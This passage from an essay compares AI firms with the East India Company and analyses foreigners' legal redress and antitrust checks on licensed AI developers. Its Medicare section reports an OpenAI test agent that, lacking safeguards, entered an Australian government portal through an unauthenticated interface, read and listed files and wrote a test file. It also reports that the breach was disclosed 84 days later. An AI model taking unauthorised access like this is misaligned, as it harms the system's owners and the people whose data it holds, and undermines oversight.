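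Phillips and Sharman list this company among the period's loss-making failures. It governed for more than 30 years without being accountable, and it paid shareholders no dividend until 1924, after its rule had ended. It did, however, keep mineral rights that later became very valuable.

### How far AI companies resemble them

If advanced AI were limited to a few states, a national AI champion would share three features with the East India Company. Its home state would keep out competitors, people abroad would depend on it, and the officials who could discipline it would answer only to voters at home. Unlike the Company, it would have no territory, army or power to tax.

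Writers who compare technology companies with the trading companies usually admit that the two differ. Dalrymple grants that technology companies have no soldiers, but he thinks the US Army's decision to commission technology executives puts them ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one way. That seems exaggerated, because a part-time lieutenant colonel takes orders, while the company's governors gave them. Indy Johar, quoted on the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, calls the company "a useful historical rhyme" and thinks today's firms have power because governments and economies depend on systems that they control. GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* goes further and says technology companies are sovereign over digital space. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* gives "Not really" as the answer to the question in its title.

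AI companies lack the East India Company's powers to tax and govern, which makes a great difference to the people who depend on them. A hospital in Kenya that stops paying for an American model loses a useful service, but a farmer in Bengal who stopped paying the company lost his land, and he could not choose another tax collector. The hospital also has a Kenyan government to speak for it, whereas the company had taken over most of the functions of the farmer's government. The famine in Bengal is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an AI company could do by raising its prices or cutting off a country.

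The comparison works better for the home state's behaviour. The Competitive Enterprise Institute uses it to argue that government shareholdings, such as the American stake in Intel, give a regulator divided loyalties. The £400,000 a year from Bengal is good evidence for this, because British ministers shared in the revenue for years before they accepted any responsibility for how the company raised it. But a state can be slow to act even when it owns no shares. Britain held none in the Royal Niger Company, and the Brass traders' complaints still changed very little.

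AI companies today look more like the English company before Plassey, when it held a few ports, depended on the goodwill of the Mughal empire, and had to bargain for permission to trade. Phillips and Sharman attribute its rise to power partly to the decline of the empire that had protected it. The *diwani* was in effect a contract under which a weak government let a foreign company run its tax office. A country that ran its tax collection or welfare payments on a foreign model it couldn't replace would be taking a small step toward such an arrangement, though it could still write the law and command the police.

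Strong governments could keep the same kind of company under control. From 1641 Japan's rulers confined the Dutch East India Company to Deshima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where they watched its traders and decided what they could sell. The company had a fleet, forts and a charter that let it wage war, but for two centuries it, and then the Dutch state that replaced it, accepted these terms in order to trade. Japan could impose these terms because it had an army and could do without the goods. Few countries that rely on foreign AI have that much leverage over their supplier.

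## Whether foreigners harmed by a licensed AI company can get redress

Where governments lack that leverage, people harmed by a foreign AI company will mostly have to rely on courts, either their own or those in the company's home country. A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website shows how much redress they could expect.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services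 Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal's server accepted instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. The agent used this to read parts of internal files, list others and write a small test file.

| Australian date, 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody; the agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
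| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| Late September | The government tells the public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the Medicare portal breach and the email. OpenAI said it spent the last month of that period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines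 updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that its chief strategy officer also apologised to a parliamentary committee.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and the portal is not supposed to contain any. So no individual is known to have a claim. But suppose the agent had also copied a Perth patient's medical records.

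### What the patient could claim in Australia

She would first have to find out about the leak. Australian law requires an organisation to tell people about a serious leak of data that it holds, but Services Australia held this data and learned of the leak only when OpenAI wrote to it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such a breach was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

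Her cheapest option would be to complain to the Australian Information Commissioner. The Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in Australia and forbids them to collect personal information by unlawful or unfair means. The commissioner can order compensation, and the federal courts can enforce the order. The sums are usually modest. In 2021 the commissioner ordered the Home Affairs department to compensate asylum seekers whose details it had published by mistake, mostly with A$500 to A$20,000 each. In 2024 a foreign company, Meta, settled the commissioner's case over the Cambridge Analytica scandal by setting up a A$50 million payment programme for Australian Facebook users.

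She could also sue. Since June 2025 Australians have had a right to damages for serious invasions of privacy, even without financial loss, up to roughly half a million Australian dollars. The invasion must have been intentional or reckless, not merely careless. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", so the patient would have to show that the company knew of a substantial risk when it gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet. The evidence for that would be in OpenAI's records. She would normally have to sue within one year of discovering the invasion, and always within three years of the invasion, so a developer that stayed silent for three years would escape this claim.

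Criminal law has the same difficulty with intention. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police told parliament they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would not require prosecutors to prove that anyone meant the agent to break in. Australia already uses this approach against companies whose representatives bribe foreign officials. The government also plans to introduce an AI law in 2027 that would create a regulator and make incident reporting compulsory, but none of these measures would compensate the patient.

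### What she could claim in the United States

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian court would have authority over it. The obvious statute to sue under is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which also allows civil claims. It covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. But the claimant needs at least $5,000 in certain kinds of loss, such as the cost of investigating and repairing a system. Services Australia might have such losses, but the patient would not.

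California's privacy statute lets people sue over data breaches, but only if they live in California. The patient would have to rely on ordinary tort law, such as a claim for intrusion into her private affairs, which again usually requires intent. In federal court she would also have to show concrete harm, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future misuse alone isn't enough to sue for damages.

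Her Australian claims are therefore stronger than her American ones. This helps her because Australia is a rich country with a working regulator, and the company wants to keep selling there. Many other people would need the American courts more, but several doctrines obstruct their claims.

### American law abroad and the Alien Tort Statute

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, as it did when it extended the federal hacking law to computers abroad. Where it did not, a claimant can still argue that the conduct the statute regulates happened in the United States. This could help foreigners harmed by an AI developer, since the staff who decide how to train, test and release a model often work in California. But it doesn't help when Congress has given foreigners no right to sue.

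For about forty years, foreigners who suffered grave abuses relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives US federal courts jurisdiction over civil claims by foreigners for violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise a few modern claims under the statute, but its later decisions narrowed that permission.

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
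| Kiobel, 2013 | The presumption against applying American law abroad covers these claims |
| Jesner, 2018 | Claimants can't sue foreign corporations |
| Nestlé, 2021 | General corporate decisions made in the United States don't make a claim domestic |
| Cisco, 2026 | Judges may not create any new claims at all |

The last case is the closest to AI. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement said that Cisco, a Californian network equipment maker, had built surveillance technology that helped China's government find and torture them. On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that only Congress should create rights to sue, especially where a case affects foreign policy. A verdict against Cisco would have required an American court to find that the Chinese authorities had broken international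 law. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026), the dissenters thought that the court was overruling its 2004 decision without admitting it. The Trump administration supported Cisco, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*.

*The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that the ruling leaves American technology companies free to aid repression abroad. Its author, David Scheffer, is a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the claimants. "Clears the way" is too strong if it suggests that the Alien Tort Statute used to restrain technology companies much, because the Supreme Court never approved a modern claim under it. But the threat of such a suit may have had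 some effect, and that threat has gone.

The ruling wouldn't affect the patient in Perth, since reading someone's medical file was never among the grave wrongs the statute covered. It would affect a dissident whose government used an American model to track her down and torture her. The Torture Victim Protection Act allows claims against individual torturers but not companies, and the court held in the same case that the Act doesn't cover those who only help. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists other federal laws that claimants may try. One covers human trafficking and forced labour, and another covers terrorism, but only Americans can sue under it.

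Claimants can also sue in state court for ordinary wrongs such as assault or false imprisonment. Federal courts can hear a foreigner's case against an American company too, if more than $75,000 is at stake. *Some Quick Thoughts on Transnational Human Rights Litigation in American Courts*, written after Kiobel, suggested using this route for claims based on international law, but after Cisco such claims look much less promising than an ordinary negligence claim. The Falun Gong claimants are now arguing that the 1789 statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over their state-law claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026). If they win, ordinary tort law could provide some of the redress that Cisco took away.

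### Bhopal and dismissal in favour of a foreign court

An American judge can dismiss a case if a court in another country is available and much better placed to hear it. After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, victims and the Indian government sued Union Carbide, the American parent of the plant's operator, in the United States. India argued that its own courts couldn't cope with a case of that size, and Union Carbide argued that they could.

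A judge in New York sent the Bhopal case to India in 1986, on condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority and drop any defence based on time limits. An appeal court kept those conditions but struck out another that would have bound the company to pay whatever India's courts ordered. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, less than a sixth of what India had claimed. That came to less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people whom Indian authorities eventually compensated.

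AI companies would find it harder to get some cases dismissed from US courts than Union Carbide did after the Bhopal disaster, where the plant, records and witnesses were in India. If an agent breaks into a foreign database during a developer's own test, the logs and engineers are probably in the United States. A case about a hospital in Nairobi that misused a model would look much more like Bhopal, because the doctors, patients and medical files would be in Kenya.

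### Government contractors and state secrets

A licensed company that works for its government may be able to share some of the government's protection from lawsuits. In Boyle (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned sued the manufacturer, arguing that he couldn't escape because the hatch was badly designed. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

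This defence fits a general-purpose AI model badly, because the government didn't specify how the developer should train it. It would fit much better if the developer had adapted the model to detailed Pentagon requirements.

Under an older doctrine, a company that follows valid government instructions can share the government's immunity, unless it broke the law or went beyond those instructions. Limiting frontier AI to a few companies that act under government orders would make this defence more useful. A developer that cut off a foreign hospital because of an export order could say that it had done what the order required.

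The Abu Ghraib prison case in Iraq shows how long a lawsuit for redress can last. Former detainees sued the American contractor CACI in 2008 over its part in their torture in 2003, and in 2024 a jury awarded three men $14 million each. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) reports that the case went through five appeals in 16 years and shrank from 20 claims to two, both under the Alien Tort Statute. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, partly because the United States, rather than Iraq, had controlled the prison.

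After the Supreme Court decided Cisco, the detainees argued that their claims survived because CACI had behaved like pirates, one of the few groups that the 1789 law still covers. The appeal court rejected this argument on 28 August and ordered the case dismissed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). CACI had long resisted the suit, and it won because the law changed rather than through its contractor defences. Other Abu Ghraib detainees did lose to a contractor defence in 2009, when the federal appeals court in Washington held that their claims would interfere with the military's conduct of war.

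The government can also get a case against a private company dismissed by claiming that a trial would reveal state secrets. Five foreigners sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. A foreigner harmed by an AI model in a classified programme would face the same risk, and might never learn which company's model it was.

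### Arbitration clauses

OpenAI's 2025 terms of use required private arbitration for most disputes with individual users and barred class actions, except for users in Europe, who had separate terms. People with small losses can seldom afford to bring a claim alone, so the ban on class actions often matters more than the arbitration requirement.

Such clauses bind customers, and the patient in Perth never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the company could hardly hold her to them. In this one respect, people harmed by an AI company they never dealt with are better off than its users.

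Foreign courts don't always enforce a company's arbitration clauses. Uber required its drivers in Ontario to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about $14,500 up front. Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause in 2020. Brazil's consumer code voids compulsory arbitration clauses in consumer contracts.

### Claims against parent companies

People harmed by multinational companies have done better in courts outside the United States. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let 1,826 Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court thought a parent company might owe a duty of care to its subsidiary's neighbours if it had helped manage the relevant activities, or had published group-wide standards and claimed to enforce them. It also found the villagers had little chance of justice in Zambia, because they couldn't pay for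 lawyers able to run such a case. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

The court took the same approach in Okpabi (2021), which let more than 40,000 people from the Niger delta continue their case against Shell over oil spills. A full trial is due in 2027. A third case, against the mining company BHP, has gone furthest. In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of a Brazilian dam, which killed 19 people. BHP said it would appeal, and a second trial is to decide the damages.

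These cases depended on the parent company being in England, but the parents of the leading American AI developers are in the United States. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary with its headquarters in London, so people abroad might be able to sue it in England over its own part in building a model. But since Britain left the European Union, English judges can again send such cases to a more suitable foreign court, so new claimants may have to prove, as the Zambians did, that they couldn't get justice at home.

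Canada has gone further than the United States. In Nevsun (2020), Eritreans said that a Canadian company's mine had used their forced labour. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed them to argue that a company can be directly liable for breaking international law. The case settled before trial, so nobody knows whether the argument would have succeeded. A Canadian AI company like Cohere could face a similar claim, but only for wrongs as serious as slavery or torture.

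### Due diligence and product liability in Europe

A French law of 2017 requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers abroad. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce the law, and people harmed by a breach can claim damages if they prove that the breach caused the harm. In the first judgment on the merits, in 2023, a court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so it does not apply to Mistral.

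The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and sharply narrowed it in February 2026. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU, a threshold the largest American AI developers could reach. Companies must comply from July 2029. The 2026 changes removed the common European rule on civil liability, so whether a victim can claim compensation depends on each country's law. The directive covers a company's own operations, which might include an AI agent escaping from a developer's own test, but it mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a product.

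The new Product Liability Directive is much more useful to injured people. It applies to products that a company puts on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. A company can't exclude this liability by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

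The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. A European in the position of the patient in Perth would have to claim under the EU's data protection law instead, which covers distress, but the compensation may be small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court accepted that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, and suggested €100 for a case in which strangers had collected Facebook users' details. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI developers' liability for negligence in 2025.

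### One loss in three countries

Suppose an American developer sells the same health assistant in Germany, Brazil and Kenya in 2027. In each country it tells one subscriber to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and each subscriber loses $50,000 in wages and medical bills.

| | Germany | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | German court | Brazilian court | Kenyan court |
| Legal basis | New product liability rules, without proof of negligence | Consumer code, without proof of negligence | Mainly negligence |
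| Main obstacle | Proving that the advice caused the injury | Years of appeals | Proving negligence without the developer's records |
| Chance of enforcing a judgment | Good | Fairly good while the company does business there | Poor without local assets |

EU rules let the German subscriber sue in Germany because the developer sold to German consumers. If the developer has a subsidiary in Ireland that counts as the importer or representative, he can enforce a judgment against the subsidiary there without starting a new case.

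The Brazilian subscriber can also sue at home, and the judge may shift the burden of proof to the company. Brazil's courts can put pressure on foreign technology companies. In 2024 a Supreme Court justice blocked the social network X until it paid its fines and named a legal representative. That dispute was with the state, so it is only indirect evidence that a private claimant could collect $50,000.

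Kenyan courts are willing to hear such cases. They ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Meta could be sued there by content moderators and by people who blamed Facebook for spreading hatred during the war in Ethiopia. Enforcing a judgment is harder. If the developer has no property in Kenya, the subscriber must take her judgment to California, where courts generally enforce final foreign judgments without reopening the merits. But they can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction by American standards. A developer that had no office in Kenya and never appeared in the case could raise this defence.

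California would apply the same test to a German or Brazilian judgment, so American law explains little of the difference between the three, which comes mostly from the law of the claimant's own country and from what the company owns nearby. The Kenyan could sue in California from the start, but a $50,000 claim is too small for the federal courts to hear on the basis of her nationality, and a contested case with medical and software experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth. The English cases were viable because thousands of people shared the costs.

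Restrictions that kept the developer out of Brazil would also remove the offices and bank accounts that Brazilian courts could use to enforce judgments against it. Brazilians could no longer be harmed as its customers, but one of its AI agents could still break into a Brazilian database.

### Losing access

Someone who loses access to a model has a much weaker case than someone whom the model injures. Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses an American model to read X-rays, and the developer withdraws it overnight. The hospital's contract probably lets the developer suspend the service and limits compensation to part of the fees. If Washington ordered the withdrawal, the developer can also argue that the law prevented it from performing the contract.

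Tort law gives the hospital little help, because most legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed after the shutdown has a physical injury, but she would have to show that the developer owed her a continuing service. A court would more likely blame the hospital for having no backup. Competition law may help if a dominant company refuses to supply, but not much if the company was obeying an order.

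Suing the US government would be harder still. Congress has exempted export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the law that lets people sue the government for torts excludes claims that arise in foreign countries. Kenya could complain to the World Trade Organization, but WTO rules make an exception for national security, and the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The hospital's loss would probably become a matter between governments, as the Nabob of the Carnatic's claim did in 1793.

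### What a licence could require

A government could remove many of these obstacles by licensing an AI company only if the company agrees to answer claims in the courts of any country where its systems cause injury. The company would also have to appoint someone there to receive claims and let Californian courts enforce the judgments. The judge in the Bhopal case imposed some of these terms, but only after the disaster. The licence could also require the company to keep its agents' logs and notify victims within days, and could rule out the contractor defence for injuries to foreign civilians.

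Governments already have similar arrangements for compensating people injured on international flights. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, a passenger doesn't have to prove negligence to recover the first $200,000 or so of damages. Passengers can often sue in the country where they live, and airlines must carry insurance.

The rules on space launches offer a model for compensating bystanders. The United States requires licensed launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million. A 1972 treaty also makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground, even if no one was negligent. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar treaty for AI would spare victims having to prove whether the company or the state was responsible.

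Insurance would cost the leading companies little. If an insurer charged 2% a year for $1 billion of cover, the premium would be $20 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. That cover would pay 20,000 claims of $50,000. However, insurers might not offer it at that price, because nobody has good data on how often AI systems cause serious harm. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Governments dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by capping plant operators' liability.

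Protecting foreigners from losing access to a model requires different licence terms. A licence could require a company to give 90 days' notice, except in emergencies, before withdrawing a model from foreign hospitals or public services, or to leave them an older model they can run themselves. The licensing state would also have to bind itself, since withdrawals it orders are harder to address than those the company chooses.

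The companies' home governments have little reason to give foreigners enforceable rights to redress, because foreigners don't vote there and the companies would object. Excluded countries are most likely to get these rights while the regime is being negotiated, when they can ask for them in return for agreeing not to build frontier AI, which the licensing states need them to do.

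## Whether competition law can check licensed AI companies

Competition authorities can sometimes act where an injured customer can't. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, gives them four main tools. They can block a merger, punish a dominant company for abusing its position, order a company to share something its rivals need, or break a company up.

These tools work by giving other sellers a chance to compete. Under a restriction regime the government itself keeps the other sellers out, and a competition authority can't sue the legislature for that.

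| Tool | Past use | How a licensing regime weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger | Nvidia gave up buying the chip designer Arm in 2022 after American, British and EU authorities raised objections | If a licensed developer fails, perhaps only another licensed developer can legally take it over |
| Punishing abuse | An American appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly | The company can say that the licence, not its own conduct, keeps rivals out |
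| Ordering access | AT&T had to license its patents from 1956 | Sharing model weights with an unlicensed rival would be illegal |
| Breaking up a company | AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 | Each successor needs a licence, chips and security clearances |

The 1956 AT&T case is the closest parallel to a licensed AI company, because the American government tolerated and regulated AT&T's telephone monopoly. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, describes how a settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists found that later innovation building on the patents rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications. The Justice Department had sued to make AT&T sell its manufacturing arm, but the Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, asked for a delay,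 and AT&T kept the business.

A competition authority could order licensed AI developers to share their methods with one another, but not with newcomers unless the government changed the licensing regime. Newcomers gained most from access to AT&T's patents.

### Asking the government for a monopoly

American antitrust law doesn't stop companies from lobbying for rules that ruin their competitors. In the early 1950s a group of railways ran a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through organisations that looked independent, and helped to persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held in the Noerr case that antitrust law doesn't cover attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to destroy a competitor. In 1965 the Pennington case extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. So even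 if Ferguson could prove that AI companies wanted safety rules in order to keep out competitors, he couldn't sue them under antitrust law for lobbying for those rules.

The protection doesn't cover sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival. It also doesn't cover everything companies do through private standards bodies. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many local governments copied that code into law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steelmakers could be liable.

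That ruling could matter soon. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies are working together on an industry standards body. If the body adopted a safety test that open-weight models could never pass, developers of those models might have an antitrust case against its members, but they would have none if the companies persuaded Congress to write the same test into law.

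### No general duty to deal with rivals

A dominant American company can usually refuse to do business with its competitors. In the Trinko case of 2004, a customer of AT&T complained that the local telephone company Verizon had given AT&T poor access to its network, which Verizon had to share under a 1996 law. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing weakens the incentive to invest and requires judges to set prices and terms, which the Court thought they do badly. It also thought antitrust law had little to add where a regulator already supervised access, so a licensed AI company could cite its own regulator as a defense against an antitrust suit.

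The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. The owner of three of the four mountains stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner, largely because the owner had no good business reason for giving up that revenue.

OpenAI came close to testing this exception in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor in August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, under a contract clause that let it leave after a change of owner. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. It said that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, and that Elon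 Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. It also cited its "new level of accountability" for its upcoming model Astra.

Cursor would probably have lost an antitrust case against OpenAI. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and users could still reach those models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic had already refused rivals, restricting access for the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, then cutting off OpenAI two months later. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude.

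The companies settled the matter themselves. OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it expired, and Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that a new agreement followed on 2 December. It gives the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, OpenAI's newest models, with stronger protections that neither side has described. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed this, but each company plainly had something to offer the other, whereas a software start-up in Nairobi would have much less to offer OpenAI.

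Cursor would be in a worse position if only two developers were licensed. A refusal by one of them would do real damage, so a court could more easily find that the developer had market power. But OpenAI's notice cited both security and a feud with a competitor, and a developer with a legal duty to know its customers could make a much stronger security argument.

### Overcharged buyers outside the United States

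The three companies in the earlier price example charged 40 without coordinating. If they secretly agreed to act as one, they would charge 60. An American customer who proved the agreement could recover three times the overcharge of 20. A hospital in Kenya that paid the same price would probably recover nothing.

The reason is the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, which excludes most export and foreign trade from American antitrust law unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect inside the United States, on American imports, or on the business of an American exporter. That effect must also give rise to the claimant's own claim. If the companies raised prices only in Africa, the hospital's claim would fail the first test, because no American buyer paid more.

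If they raised prices everywhere, the hospital would fail at the second. The Supreme Court decided this in the 2004 Empagran case, which concerned a worldwide cartel that had fixed vitamin prices. Distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in Washington over vitamins they had bought outside the United States. The court held that they had no claim if their losses were independent of the harm to Americans. It worried that American courts would otherwise override other countries' choices about how to punish cartels.

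The distributors then argued that their losses were not independent of American prices. If those prices had stayed low, traders would have bought vitamins in the United States and resold them abroad, so the cartel had to raise prices everywhere. The appeal court accepted in 2005 that this might be true but found the link too indirect. The argument would be even weaker for AI, because a developer that checks its customers' locations can stop most resale.

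Americans can face a similar barrier when the cartel is foreign. A New York jury found in 2013 that Chinese companies had fixed the price of vitamin C, and the award came to about $147 million after tripling. The companies said their government had required them to fix prices, and in 2021 an appeal court dismissed the case out of respect for Chinese law. Chinese AI companies that acted under a licence could try the same defence.

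### Export cartels and American AI packages

Congress has also given exporters two ways to cooperate openly. The first, the Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918, lets American competitors agree on prices abroad through an association formed solely to export goods. They must register the association with the Federal Trade Commission, and it must not restrain trade at home or hurt American exporters outside the group. Hollywood studios used the Act from 1945 to negotiate jointly with foreign governments.

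Export trade certificates, created in the same 1982 legislation as the limit on foreign claims, also cover services. The Commerce Department issues them with the Justice Department's agreement. A holder faces no criminal charge or triple damages for the conduct its certificate covers. Anyone harmed by that conduct can still claim actual damages by showing that it broke the legal standards for certificates, but courts presume that it didn't, and a claimant who loses pays the company's legal costs. The standards protect American prices and rival American exporters, but not foreign buyers.

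The US programme for exporting AI could in principle use both exemptions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, with federal loans and diplomatic help for the winners. Most such groups wouldn't need an exemption, because a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer that sell a package together don't compete much with one another and so have little opportunity to fix prices.

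An exemption would matter if rival developers joined one group, or if the groups divided countries between them. The 1918 Act's exemption would cover chips and servers but not cloud services or access to a model over the internet. Federal funding could also prevent the exemption from applying. In 1968 the Supreme Court refused to exempt sales of fertiliser that the United States had paid for as aid to South Korea, because American taxpayers bore the cost.

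A certificate fits better, since it could cover an agreement that one developer will serve Kenya and another Brazil. American prices would have to stay the same, and the agreement could not substantially restrain American exporters left out of it. An American start-up could object on the second ground, but the Kenyan and Brazilian governments would have no such right. If the Commerce Department divided up the countries itself, there might be no private agreement to challenge.

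Importing countries can apply their own law, however. In 1988 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that the 1918 Act protected American wood pulp exporters from European competition law, because the Act permitted joint pricing but didn't require it. South Africa pursued an American soda ash association for about nine years before the association admitted price fixing in 2008 and paid a fine of R9.7 million, little more than $1 million. A country can do this only if it has a capable competition authority and the company has something to lose there.

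### European and British rules

A dominant company has more duties in the EU than in the United States. EU law forbids it to charge excessive prices, while the US Supreme Court said in Trinko that charging monopoly prices is lawful. In 2021, after an investigation, a South African drug maker agreed to cut its European prices for six cancer medicines by an average of 73%. Such cases are rare because an authority has to decide what a fair price would be. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines on when dominant companies break the law by excluding rivals, but National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) notes that they do not cover excessive pricing.

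The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids part of the difficulty by setting duties in advance. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines, app stores or operating systems. The usual threshold is €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper must, for example, let rivals connect to some of its services and may not favour its own products in search results. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

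The Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not list AI models. The Commission had designated no cloud service or AI assistant by the end of 2025. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must share search data, including with AI chatbots, and give rivals access to Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. In December 2025 it opened a case against Meta under ordinary competition law, over a policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in Italy the same month.

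Since January 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for that company. In October 2025 it gave Google that status in search, covering Google's AI-written summaries but not, for now, the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of those summaries. The CMA has found it harder to examine investments in AI developers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside merger control because Microsoft didn't control OpenAI.

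These rules would help most with problems that restriction doesn't cause, such as a cloud company favouring its own model. If Washington barred a model from export, the European Commission couldn't realistically order the developer to supply it.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

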